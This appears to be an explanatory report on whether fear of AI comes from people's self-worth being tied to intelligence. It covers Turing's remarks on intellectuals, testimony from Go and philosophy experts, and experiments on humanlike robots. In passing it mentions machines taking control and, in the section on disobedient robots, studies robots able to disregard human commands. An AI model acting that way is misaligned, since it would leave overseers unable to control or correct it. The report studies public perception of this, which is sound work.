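# Is fear of AI driven by identity tied to intelligence? Who worries about AI, and why

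## What the claim says and how fear of AI is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people do with their minds, such as writing, translating, programming or proving theorems. Its abilities have grown fast since about 2020, and public argument over its dangers has grown too. People expect familiar harms, such as lost jobs, fraud and surveillance, as well as unprecedented ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, and some other scientists think that machines cleverer than people could cause human extinction. Writers on the subject call such a machine a superintelligence, and use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future.

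Critics of warnings about advanced AI usually dispute the reasoning behind them. Some also offer a psychological explanation, that people fear advanced AI because they value intelligence, especially their own, and a smarter machine threatens that. The idea goes back at least to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that intellectuals had a special reason to dislike the idea of a thinking machine. This explanation is hard to assess as it stands because it comes in several forms and "fear of AI" can mean several things.

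### Three versions of the claim

According to the self-worth version of the claim, people fear AI because it threatens the intelligence they base their self-worth on. In *Here in the year of superintelligence, I’m grateful I’m bad at math*, Poulos (2026) describes academics in despair at the "living death" that AI brings to anyone "whose identity and worth is merely intellectual".

According to the overrating version of the claim, clever people fear AI because they overestimate what intelligence can achieve. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through clever people to an all-knowing machine. The psychiatrist and blogger Alexander quotes this passage in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

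According to the projection version, people fear AI because they attribute their own ambition or ruthlessness to it. Document Journal's *The Existential Paranoia Fueling Elon Musk's Fear of AI* (2018) says of technology leaders, "They fear their ethics being turned back on them."

These versions of the claim need different evidence. A person can overestimate intelligence while basing her self-worth on something else, such as tennis. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh argues that power comes more from authority and trust than from scheming ability. He attributes the mistake to intuitions formed by games such as Go and Diplomacy, not to self-esteem. Projection requires people to be ruthless, but they need not prize intelligence. The "tech barons" in Boing Boing's *Why does Elon Musk think that AI is going to kill us* (2018) fear an AI too much like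 themselves in its pursuit of profit. Only the self-worth version makes identity the cause of the fear.

### Risk judgement, worry and AI anxiety

A risk judgement is a belief about how likely or how bad a harm from AI is, regardless of how the person feels about it. Worry is any concern about AI that a person reports in a survey. AI anxiety is an unpleasant emotional state about AI, which psychologists measure with questionnaire scales.

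Suppose an actuary, Marta, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century at 5%, having estimated it much as she would price flood insurance. She thinks that risk is appallingly high and is worried enough to tell a pollster she is concerned, but she feels almost no anxiety and sleeps well. Her brother, a translator, is so anxious that he feels sick whenever he opens the job listings, but he has never thought about extinction and would put its probability at zero. The self-worth version explains a feeling, so it is obviously relevant to him. To apply it to Marta, its supporters would have to show that a feeling she does not report produced her 5% estimate.

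Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had estimated the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts a September 2026 broadcast in which Hinton told a BBC interviewer that the estimate was "not unreasonable", and she could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." A headline about "fear of AI" would cover both the risk judgement evident in his remark and the emotion evident in hers.

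In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, Jo (2026) distinguishes anxiety about keeping up, about losing a job or role, about opaque systems beyond one's control, about the boundary between humans and machines, and about catastrophe. The review places threats to self-worth under job loss, because a job supplies identity and a sense of competence as well as pay, and gives fear for human survival its own category. Jo acknowledges that one kind of anxiety can lead to another, such as when distrust of AI systems grows into fear for human survival. Jo also describes AI anxiety as a whole as a response to threats to people's roles, autonomy and value. That description is compatible with injured self-worth leading to fear of extinction, but the review does not trace such a path. Jo says clinicians have to work out whether a patient's fear reflects realistic risks or has grown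 out of proportion to them, so the review does not treat anxiety itself as a sign of error.

Scales that measure fear of AI mostly ask about more immediate concerns than existential risk, so a high score doesn't show whether someone believes in that risk. A widely used one is the AI Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in 2019. Its 21 statements, which respondents rate on a seven-point scale, include "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious", as *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* reports. The statements fall into four groups: learning, job replacement, "sociotechnical blindness" and "AI configuration", which concerns finding humanlike AI frightening. Researchers interpret sociotechnical blindness differently. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* defines it as people's lack of knowledge about AI, whereas Jo takes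 it to concern dependence on AI and the exclusion of humans. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), students rated eleven statements about learning and job replacement, and the fear that AI "may make us even lazier" had the highest average (4.46, with 4 as the neutral point).

Other researchers measure perceived threat, which is closer to a judgement. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) surveyed 891 people about AI in lending, recruitment and medical treatment. The scale separates four classes of AI function because people may find one use of AI threatening and another harmless.

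### From self-worth to a belief in danger

The self-worth version explains why someone believes that AI is dangerous only if four things are true of that person. Her self-worth must rest on intelligence. She must feel that AI's ability threatens her self-worth. She must respond to that threat with fear rather than denial. Finally, she must express her fear of becoming worthless as a belief that AI is dangerous, such as the belief that it will kill everyone.

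The first half of this chain is plausible for some people. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* defines perceived AI threat as the belief that AI may harm one's opportunities, the value of one's capabilities, one's career or one's social status, and separates it from a generally negative attitude to the technology. This definition combines lost income with lost standing, but the self-worth version of the claim concerns only lost standing. *Artificial intelligence and the fears of academia* (2026), an article in the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna, suggests that an exaggerated reaction to a compromising report may reflect fear of a future in which knowledge no longer marks social status. That fear is almost entirely about self-worth, but it is a fear of losing rank rather than of dying.

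The chain from threatened self-worth to fear looks most fragile where a person could respond with denial instead. For someone whose standing depends on being clever, deciding that the machine is not really clever is easier than being terrified of it. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, raises a related possibility, that people whose identity AI threatens will change their criteria for what it means to be human. Ynetnews' *Why even the smartest minds are in denial about AI* uses threatened expertise to explain why clever people dismiss the technology, and says outright that the major fear is of expertise becoming worthless, not of a machine takeover. The same threat to self-worth is therefore used to explain both people who expect catastrophe and people who scoff at the idea. Unless the self-worth version of the claim predicts beforehand who will react in which way, it can be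 made to fit anyone's reaction.

The last step, from private fear to a belief that AI is dangerous, has the least support. Poulos describes academics who feel "despair or futility", but he does not say that they have come to expect extinction.

### Five predictions

If the chain holds, it should have effects that other explanations would not predict. The following five predictions are original to this report.

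1. People who prize intelligence worry more than others with equal knowledge of AI. The condition about knowledge is there because people who prize intelligence may simply have read more about the subject. Even a clean result would leave a rival standing. Prospect accuses the technology companies of believing in their own special genius and of implying that AI is dangerous because it is the product of that genius. This is pride, with no injury in it, and it would give the same correlation.

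2. Evidence of a machine's intellectual ability raises fear more than evidence of its economic or physical power. A realistic threat, meaning a perceived threat to jobs, safety or resources, should work the other way round. A mathematical proof makes good test material. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that a model had solved one of the "millennium problems" of mathematics, the news could wound a mathematician's pride without putting anyone in physical danger. There is a complication: a reader may reasonably infer that a machine able to prove theorems can also plan or hack, and grow more afraid with pride untouched.

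3. Affirming another source of worth lowers the fear. Poulos offers himself as a case. He was a gifted child whose standing collapsed with his mathematics grades, and he says that religious faith has left him grateful where others despair. One memoir cannot carry the point. An experimenter, however, could have a random half of the participants write about family or faith before they read about AI, and then compare the two halves. Of the five predictions this one comes closest to the supposed cause, because the experimenter changes it directly.

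4. Worry concentrates in educated and intellectual groups. This is the easiest prediction to check and a weak one, since education goes with income, occupation, news reading and much else.

5. The stated worries concern status and meaning. Here the self-worth version is in some tension with itself. If people express wounded pride as a belief in danger, then a defender can treat talk of extinction as pride in disguise, and no answer to any survey would count against the theory. The prediction has force only for a defender who accepts that at least some of the original complaint should show through when people say in their own words what troubles them.

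### How surveys ask about AI

Four formats recur, and they do not measure the same thing.

People in the technology world call their probability estimate "p(doom)", which Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, explains as the probability that the machines we are building will doom our species. Such estimates record how likely people think doom is, but not how they feel about it. They are also harder to compare than they look, because they may cover different periods. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites estimates by Alexander of between one in five and one in three for human extinction by AI, and notes that Alexander gives no dates. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers a single decade, so Hubinger could be the more pessimistic of the two about the next ten years. Survey answers are also hard to compare if the question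 leaves out the period, or asks about "catastrophe" without saying whether anyone survives it.

A concern rating measures how worried respondents are on a scale, for instance from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Two respondents may both tick "very concerned", one because of a 1% chance of extinction and the other because they are sure that AI will produce more spam.

In the third format, people compare two feelings. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes respondents more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The answer "more concerned than excited" doesn't measure how strong either feeling is, so someone who is excited about AI but slightly more concerned gives the same answer as someone who dreads it.

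The answer also doesn't show what the concern is about, since people with different worries can give the same answer. In *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who sees "many different kinds of anxieties" in the hostility to AI: over jobs, powerful companies, billionaires, the environment, social effects and which skills to keep. Lichtenberg adds a theory closer to the self-worth version, that AI exposes who already knows how to think, and reports that Narayanan more or less agreed when pressed.

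An open question lets respondents name the worry themselves. Jo recommends one to clinicians: "What are your greatest concerns regarding an AI-driven future?" Jo also suggests asking patients whether they have ever felt that AI might diminish their professional role or value. That question may be useful to clinicians, but it would be worthless as a test of the fifth prediction because it suggests the answer. Even with open questions, people tend to mention whatever has been in the news, and somebody has to sort the replies into categories.

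### Who answers, and what a difference between groups can show

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Suppose a survey about AI risk goes to 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are worried. Half of the worried researchers reply, because the subject matters to them, but only a tenth of the other 800 do. The survey then has 100 worried respondents and 80 unworried ones, so 56% of respondents are worried when the true share is 20%. Sending the survey to 10,000 people would give the same result if they replied at the same rates. The survey could also understate worry, if worried researchers were tired of questionnaires and replied less often. A low response rate produces this error only when the decision to reply is related to the answer. Pollsters can correct for differences in age or education by giving more weight to the groups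 that replied less, but they cannot do this for worry, because its true level is what they are trying to find out.

Even perfect samples would not show why people worry about AI. If professors worried more than plumbers, the reason might be that AI threatens their self-worth more. But professors might also know more about AI, do work that current systems imitate better, or have friends who often talk about it. Any of these could produce the same difference between the groups, and the extra worry might even come from the professors who care least about being clever.

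Sometimes people worry about AI before they join the group whose worry is being studied. The forum thread *Is this true?* asks for data on a remark by the investor Paul Graham that people who understand AI well worry more than people who understand it poorly. One contributor replies that many people went into machine learning because of LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a regular topic. If so, they would have brought the worry with them, and their expertise would not explain it. The contributor wants a control group of specialists who reached their conclusions without the forum. Testing the self-worth version of the claim requires a similar comparison, between people who know the same amount about AI and have heard the same arguments but differ in how much their self-worth depends on being clever.

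## Intelligence as a source of self-worth, from Turing to today's experts

The self-worth version of the claim has a respected precedent in Alan Turing, who commented on the pride of intellectuals in talks and papers from 1947 to 1951. His comments are short, though, and he did not make the same point each time. They mostly explain why clever people refuse to believe in thinking machines, and do much less to explain why those people would find such machines dangerous.

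### What Turing said about intellectuals

In February 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He divided the people who would work with it into masters, who would write its instructions, and servants, who would feed it with cards. He expected the computer to take over both jobs in time, but he thought the masters might not let it. To protect their positions, they might surround their work with mystery and answer any dangerous suggestion with "well chosen gibberish". Their motive in this story is job security, and they respond by obfuscating rather than raising an alarm.

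A year later, in a report called "Intelligent Machinery", Turing listed five objections to the idea of a thinking machine. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have "any rivals in intellectual power". He wrote that this unwillingness occurs as much among intellectual people as among others. He added that intellectual people "have more to lose", but he did not claim that they resist the idea more. He thought that everyone who did admit the possibility found it very disagreeable, just as they would dislike being overtaken by another animal species. He considered the objection purely emotional and in no real need of an answer, though he supposed that building the machines would have some effect on it.

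*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* notes that the 1947 talk and the 1948 report remained unpublished in Turing's lifetime. He first published a version of these ideas in 1950.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He thought this attitude affected most people who considered the matter, because we like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation. He said it was likely to be quite strong among intellectuals, because they prize thinking more than other people do and are readier to treat it as what makes humans superior.

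This time Turing did expect intellectuals to react more strongly, but with disbelief. An intellectual who reacted this way would tell a pollster that no machine will ever think, and the pollster would count her as unworried. The passage does describe dread, but the dread pushes her towards that comforting belief. The self-worth version needs the same dread to make people believe that AI will do something terrible. Maybe it does in some people, but Turing offers no support for that. Psychologists have since run experiments on the denial he described.

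The pride Turing described isn't quite the same as basing self-worth on one's own intelligence. His intellectual values thinking because it places humans above animals and machines, so she feels a distinctiveness threat, the sense that machines erode what sets humans apart. A professor could mind that a great deal without caring whether she is the cleverest person in her department, and a chess champion might care enormously about his own rank but not about humanity's. Turing said the objection called for consolation more than refutation, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls. He gave no evidence for his remark about intellectuals, so he was right to say only "likely".

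Turing came closer to discussing danger in two BBC radio talks of 1951. In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory" he expected great opposition to building the machines from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. These intellectuals now accept that the machine is possible but want to stop it. Unemployment is a realistic threat, though Turing thought they were probably mistaken, since there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. He also predicted that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. That forecast was his own, and he did not attribute it to the intellectuals worried about their jobs.

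The other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", contains the passage nearest to the modern claim. Turing said that a machine might think more intelligently than we do, and that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He spoke of "danger and humiliation" together, compared the prospect to being superseded by the pig or the rat, and called it remote but near enough to give us anxiety. But he did not derive the danger from the humiliation. He said we would feel humbled even if we kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. The humiliation would therefore remain even with the danger under control, which is a good reason to treat the two separately.

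The passages can be read as satire of intellectuals in powerful positions, and the circumstances fit that reading. In November 1946 Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, wrote to *The Times* that the new machines would "in no way replace thought". A few days earlier, the mathematical physicist Douglas Hartree had written to the same paper that they could do only what people instructed them to do. Turing made his remark about gibberish three months later, possibly with some of his targets in the audience. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson declared that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from emotions it felt. Turing told *The Times* that this was perhaps a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

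Darwin, Hartree and Jefferson were eminent men who distinguished their own work from routine work, which a machine might do. If Turing was writing satire, he wanted machines to erase that distinction, so that the eminent would become ordinary people and power would spread more evenly. On this reading, he looked forward to seeing at least some people humbled. It would also explain why he focused on denial, which was the response he faced. Other readers have taken the same remarks as gentle mockery of people who panic about machines. That would bring the remarks closer to the modern claim, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1950 paper, where he teases people who say that machines *cannot* think.

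In his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said the paper was intended less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda". A jibe at one's opponents is weak evidence of what they are thinking, though propaganda can contain good psychology. It is even weaker evidence about people seventy-five years later who hold the opposite opinion.

### Experts on their own dread

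Turing was guessing at other people's motives. Some people whose status depends on their thinking have since described their own, which is much better evidence of whether the feeling exists at all.

The starkest case is Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go who lost to Google's program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, quotes him as saying that losing to AI "in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing", and that even if he became the number one there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated". Lee's distress was almost entirely about losing worth, or at least rank, and did not depend on any prediction that a Go program would harm people.

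Bret Taylor, who chairs the board of OpenAI and made his career in programming, told the podcast *Acquired* in August 2025 that AI was making obsolete "the thing I self-identify with", as Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Chairman Says AI Is Destroying His Sense of Who He Is*. Taylor expected an uncomfortable transition in which AI disrupts how people identify their own worth, "either as a person or as an employee". He was describing a loss of both self-worth and work. The headline makes him sound more desperate than the quotations do, since he presented the change as a period of transition and compared AI tools to an Iron Man suit for everyone who uses them.

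Wilkins advises readers to be skeptical of Taylor's fears. Taylor co-founded Sierra, a $4.5 billion startup that depends on persuading companies to hand over whole departments, such as customer service, to its AI. His business could benefit if people think AI can replace even him. This is a fair reason to doubt what he implies about the technology's power, but a weaker reason to doubt his discomfort, since that would be an odd thing to advertise.

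Douglas Hofstadter, the computer scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, has spoken of his terror and depression at "an oncoming tsunami" that will catch all of humanity off guard. According to Lederman, Hofstadter dreads more than losing work or machines killing us. He fears that even a gentle superintelligence would be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". His fear that everything humans do, his own work included, will look tiny fits distinctiveness threat better than injured personal pride.

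Hofstadter is also the best candidate here for the self-worth explanation, because he feels inferior and also fears destruction. That doesn't show that one feeling caused the other. If he had concluded on purely technical grounds that something vastly cleverer than humans was coming, he would have reason to feel both inferior and unsafe, without either feeling causing the other.

### Lederman's argument with himself

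Lederman, a philosophy professor at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the fullest account. Since the release of ChatGPT, he has had fits of dread about once a week at the thought that everyone will lose their job. He grew up in a house where scientists were heroes and discoveries were life's highest achievements. His own heroes were the polar explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott, and he compares what worries him to Scott's devastation at reaching the South Pole a month after Amundsen. He fears that if machines get to all the ideas first, humans will no longer be able to devote their lives to discovery.

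He rejects the pessimistic conclusion that AI threatens an irreparable loss to humanity, though he writes that "a part of me would like this to be true." He argues that a world in which machines make all the discoveries can still contain what made discoveries worth having. Alexander Fleming, for example, discovered penicillin and saved a vast number of lives. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because what mattered was the suffering he ended, not being first.

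He gives a similar answer about work that meets other people's needs. He grants that such work is good in itself and that its disappearance would be a loss. But he thinks most work is bad for most people, and that it would be strangely narcissistic to regret the end of disease "just because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero". In his view, love, friendship, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for the loss.

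The dread remains despite the argument. He explains that one can grieve for something and still believe the world is better without it. His example is the dialects of Val Camonica, an Alpine valley where his in-laws live. The dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts and chestnuts dried on a grate, but the young no longer speak them. He thinks it is reasonable to grieve for that, yet even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, when they could not always be sure of a meal.

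Much of what he feels is loss of worth. He says that he was trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it, that in his world the prize goes to whoever gets there first, and that he wouldn't know how to be proud of a life of family, art and games. But he locates the core of his dread in the expectation that a superintelligence's work would be beyond him. He doesn't consider himself a star, and places his work in "a little backwater of human thought". He values understanding enough of what the stars are doing to feel part of a joint effort. Losing that would be a loss of meaning, or perhaps of belonging, which a person could feel keenly without thinking highly of their own intelligence.

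The same essay quotes two mathematicians who respond differently, Akshay Venkatesh and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Venkatesh writes that mechanising thought will change our understanding of what mathematics is, and Lederman takes him to suggest that the subject might come to be more about human understanding than about answers. Tao envisions machines proving thousands of theorems at once. Neither man laments these changes in the quoted remarks, so even mathematicians with the most to lose don't always sound afraid. But the remarks are about the field and don't show how either man feels.

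Alex Fischer, a physicist working on quantum computing, commented under the essay that if AI makes him obsolete as an explorer of ideas, he will make cave exploration his life's purpose, since deep caves are the last places on Earth where humans map the unknown in person. He admits that good enough robots would spoil this too. Like Poulos, whose religious faith left him grateful where other people despaired, Fischer has a source of purpose besides his intellectual work. His plan also suggests that he prizes exploring more than the intelligence he uses to do it.

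### From grief to a forecast of disaster

If all of this testimony is sincere, it confirms the first part of the chain for a handful of people, who base their sense of worth or purpose on intellectual work, feel that machines threaten it, and respond with distress rather than denial. In 1950 Turing would have expected denial, but he also guessed that building the machines would weaken people's resistance to the idea. That may be what has happened. Lee Sedol, for example, had already lost to a machine, which made denial harder than it was when such machines were hypothetical.

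If that is right, the same pride could produce denial early on and grief later, which would answer the complaint that the self-worth version can be made to fit any reaction. But this is a conjecture, and it predicts grief rather than a belief in extinction.

The grief may not have much to do with intelligence either. Lederman describes how his in-laws dried hay by hand as children and how an older generation did its laundry at the village's public fountains. Machines made the work easier, but the villagers also felt some bitterness and grief at losing the gossip at the fountains and the picnics at haymaking. Nobody would explain their grief by saying that they overvalued their own cleverness, and a philosopher who mourns philosophy might be going through much the same thing.

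His essay is particularly useful on the last step, from a feeling to a belief, because he noticed himself taking it. His dread made him want to conclude that a world without necessary work would be worse than ours. In a reply to a reader, he writes that many people's negative attitude towards even the best outcome is "personal grief rather than well-founded belief". This is the self-worth version, or something close to it, from someone who has the feeling himself.

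It concerns a different belief, though. He asks whether life would be good if AI met all our needs, and he deliberately assumes that things go well. When a reader named Dave objected that AI might leave many people worrying about food, shelter and violence, he agreed completely and called such practical questions more important. He says that he doesn't know how fast the technology will move, and that it makes no difference to the core of his dread whether human redundancy comes in two years or two hundred. The date would matter much more to a forecaster. Marta, the imaginary actuary who estimates a 5% chance of extinction this century, would have to change her estimate if the machines weren't due for two hundred years.

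His diagnosis may not even apply to everyone he has in mind. Another reader, Jason Polak, called a world without necessary work a "dreadful dystopia", mainly because he thinks most people cannot find meaning in hobbies and games. He accused academics of being sheltered on this point. Polak may be wrong, but his argument is about what ordinary people need, and it would need an answer even if he were grieving too.

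People who feel threatened by AI are probably also more likely to be heard. A mathematician who shrugs at ChatGPT has little reason to write an essay about it, and a chairman who said he felt fine would not have given Wilkins a headline. Hyman Rosen, who had been retired for over four years, did write in to say that he looks for no meaning in life, enjoys films and video games, and doubts that AI will change as much as either the believers or the dreaders expect. Lederman replied that people's responses were strikingly diverse. A comment thread isn't a representative sample, but it is a reminder that the testimony shows that the feeling exists, not how common it is. The testimony is even weaker evidence that the feeling is more common among people who expect catastrophe, which would have to be true for the self-worth version to hold.

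A better way to check the last step is to look for people who feel the grief or forecast catastrophe, but not both. Taylor seems to feel only the grief. He reports a disrupted sense of worth, but in the remarks Wilkins quotes he is hopeful about productivity and doesn't mention catastrophe. Lederman is a less clear case, because he sets catastrophe aside without denying it and at one point adds the proviso "if the world doesn't end".

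Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is an example of the reverse. In March 2023 he said that it would be "crazy not to be a little bit afraid" of AI, and that May he spoke to a US Senate committee about the dangers of superintelligence. But he is calm about meaning. He says the jobs of the future may look fake to us, but he has "no doubt" that they will feel important and satisfying to the people doing them. Wilkins regards the warnings as a sales tactic, and Altman's calm also suits his business, which sells automation, so his statements are weak evidence either way.

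Yue Tu, another of the essay's readers, has no obvious product to sell. He expects machines to become the dominant form of intelligence, perhaps by the middle of the next century, and humans to be to them roughly what monkeys are to us now. He doesn't think AI will eradicate humanity, but he does predict that humans will permanently lose control over the future, which also counts as an existential risk. He recommends accepting this loss with humility.

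Turing had as much intellectual standing to lose as the people he spent years teasing, whose pride was hurt by the idea of machines taking control. He told a radio audience to expect that outcome, and nothing in the surrounding text suggests that the idea hurt his own pride. It is unclear how seriously he meant the forecast, since he made it in the same half-joking talk as his remark about intellectuals and their jobs.

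## Experiments on machines as a threat to human distinctiveness

People who describe their own dread can show that it exists, but they may be wrong about its cause. Experiments are better at finding causes. If researchers randomly assign participants to see different machines, and those who see one machine worry more than those who see another, something about the machine probably made the difference. Over the past decade or so, psychologists have run many such experiments, mostly with robots, to find out whether machines disturb people by being too humanlike.

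### Machines as a rival group

The idea comes from social identity theory, which holds that people get part of their sense of who they are from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to be distinct from others and to compare well with them. A group that becomes too similar is therefore unwelcome even if it does no harm. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, compare humanlike robots to impostors. They cite a study in which gay participants judged that a straight person who claimed to be gay was blurring the boundary between the two groups. A robot that could pass for a person would similarly blur the boundary between humans and machines, although it wouldn't have chosen to deceive anyone.

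Intergroup threat theory distinguishes realistic threats, such as those to jobs or safety, from identity threats, such as those to a group's values or uniqueness. When the rival is a machine, an identity threat is essentially a threat to human distinctiveness. A machine can pose either kind of threat without the other. For example, a robot that packs boxes might take people's jobs without making anyone wonder what a human being is, while a program that writes moving poems might trouble people who have never earned money from poetry.

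In this theory, machines threaten human distinctiveness more by being similar to people than by being superior to them. A crane can lift far more than any weightlifter without threatening anyone's sense of being human. In the self-worth version of the claim, by contrast, a machine hurts people by being better at the thing they are proud of.

Someone who does feel threatened by a machine might become afraid of it, or turn hostile towards it, its makers or some other group of people. She might deny that it can really do what it appears to do, as Turing expected of intellectuals, or decide that other human qualities matter more than the ones it has matched. Or she might embrace it as a tool and come to think of herself as someone who works well with it. The self-worth version holds only if fear is the usual response, or at least a common one.

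### Robots that look human

Ferrari and her co-authors expected people to fear robots that look human, but not all robots. In their first study, 182 Italians each looked at photographs of one robot. Some saw a mechanical robot, such as a four-legged machine used at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Others saw a humanoid, which has a roughly human body but is obviously a machine. The rest saw an android, a robot that closely copies human appearance, such as a replica of the novelist Philip K. Dick.

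Participants then rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that it could easily be used for evil, and that it would soon control humans. The average rating was 3.23 for androids, 2.62 for humanoids and 2.19 for mechanical robots. The gap between androids and mechanical robots was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large by the standards of social psychology. But 4 was the neutral point, so even the people who saw an android tended to disagree with the statements.

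In the second study, 51 psychology students, all but two of them women, rated all three types of robot on perceived damage and on how much they blurred the difference between humans and machines. Androids scored 4.47 for blurring, against 2.72 for humanoids and 1.73 for mechanical robots. Androids also scored highest for damage, at 4.16, which is barely past neutral. When the researchers accounted for the blurring ratings, the effect of robot type on perceived damage was much smaller but did not disappear. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that people think androids are harmful partly because they blur the boundary between humans and machines. Other researchers have since replicated this pattern.

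These results offer some support for the step from a threatened identity to a belief in danger, which is the weakest step in the self-worth version. Two of the four statements are about danger rather than identity, and the researchers say the pattern was similar for each statement. The support is limited because the experimenters chose which robots people saw but did not control how blurred the boundary felt, and a student who disliked androids might have agreed with anything bad about them. The belief could also be reasonable, since a robot that passes for human would be useful to a fraudster, and people can recognize this without feeling that their identity is threatened.

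The androids' appearance also seems to have bothered people more than the minds they imagined androids had, which is hard to square with a claim about intelligence. Participants in the first study rated androids only slightly higher than humanoids on abilities such as planning and self-control (3.17 against 2.89, a difference that could easily be chance), yet they thought androids more damaging. The researchers also could not explain the perceived damage by how much feeling people attributed to the robots.

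### Robots that outperform people

A better test of the self-worth version would vary what the machine can do. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) varied both ability and appearance. In the study, 311 Americans recruited online each watched a four-minute film made to look like a documentary. It included an interview with either the Geminoid HI-2, an android modelled on its engineer, or the NAO, a humanoid that is clearly a machine. In half of the films, the robot and the narrator claimed that the new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they claimed only that the robots could do these things.

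Participants then rated the threat from robots in general. One statement about realistic threat was that robots pose a direct threat to human safety in the long run, and one about identity threat was that advances in robotics are "threatening to human uniqueness". The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| What participants saw | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|
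| Android that outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Humanoid that outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 |

An android's claim of superiority raised both kinds of threat. When the humanoid made the same claim, the ratings fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. Superior ability didn't matter on its own, although the researchers had expected it to. The combination of a human face and superior ability had a small effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

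If being outdone were enough to hurt people, the humanoid that claimed to beat them at chess should have hurt them too. A defender of the self-worth version could reply that people only compare themselves with rivals who are similar enough to them. I think this is a fair reply, but it makes the experiment hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no face but writes like a person.

Yogeeswaran and colleagues suspect that people would treat a sufficiently machine-like robot as an appliance, but they did not include one in their study. They also combined physical and mental skills, so their results can't show whether a robot's mental skills frighten people more than its physical ones, as the self-worth version predicts.

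Before the main experiment, the researchers asked another 85 people how capable the two robots seemed. On average, they rated both robots at about 6 out of 7 for mental tasks such as chess and 5.7 for physical tasks, based on little more than the robots' own claims. These averages show little of the scoffing Turing would have expected from some people, but chess is an easy case, since computers have beaten the best human players for decades, and the participants were ordinary internet users rather than the intellectuals he had in mind. Still, people who felt a strong need to deny a machine's ability would have been unlikely to rate the robots so highly.

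People may find a machine's superior mental ability more unsettling when the ability is stranger than playing chess. In a doctoral dissertation, Grundke reports two online experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, in which people found robots that could read human minds eerie. They were less averse to robots that read emotions, which humans can also do. This looks like a reaction to superiority, but mind-reading also invades privacy, and most people would presumably dislike it in another person too.

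### Robots that can disobey

The experiment most relevant to worries about losing control of AI tested how people react to robots that can disobey. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. Some participants were told that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those told the robots were autonomous rated robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, safety and human identity. They were also more negative about robots and more opposed to robotics research.

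Both kinds of threat helped explain the opposition, but realistic threat often explained it better. Yogeeswaran and colleagues also found that the more people saw robots as a threat, the less they supported robotics research, and the correlation was stronger for realistic threat (−0.45) than for identity threat (−0.30). So people seem to feel that machines erode what is special about humans, but concern about jobs and safety is more closely tied to opposition to the research.

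A robot that can ignore a command to stop is more dangerous than one that can't, and people can recognize this without feeling that their identity is threatened. But disobedience also raised identity threat. Perhaps people regard having a will of one's own as part of what makes humans special. If so, a robot's ability to disobey could make it seem both more dangerous and more like us, and the two kinds of threat would rise together without either causing the other. They were strongly correlated (0.65) in the experiment with the android and the humanoid, but that correlation doesn't show that identity threat makes people see danger.

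The effect of autonomy on feelings may be fragile, too. In *Robocalypse?*, 163 German university students read descriptions of a robot called VIVA. Those who read about a highly autonomous VIVA said they felt more conflicted about it, but the number of conflicting thoughts and feelings they reported was no higher. The difference in felt conflict was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other factors.

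### Changing what counts as human

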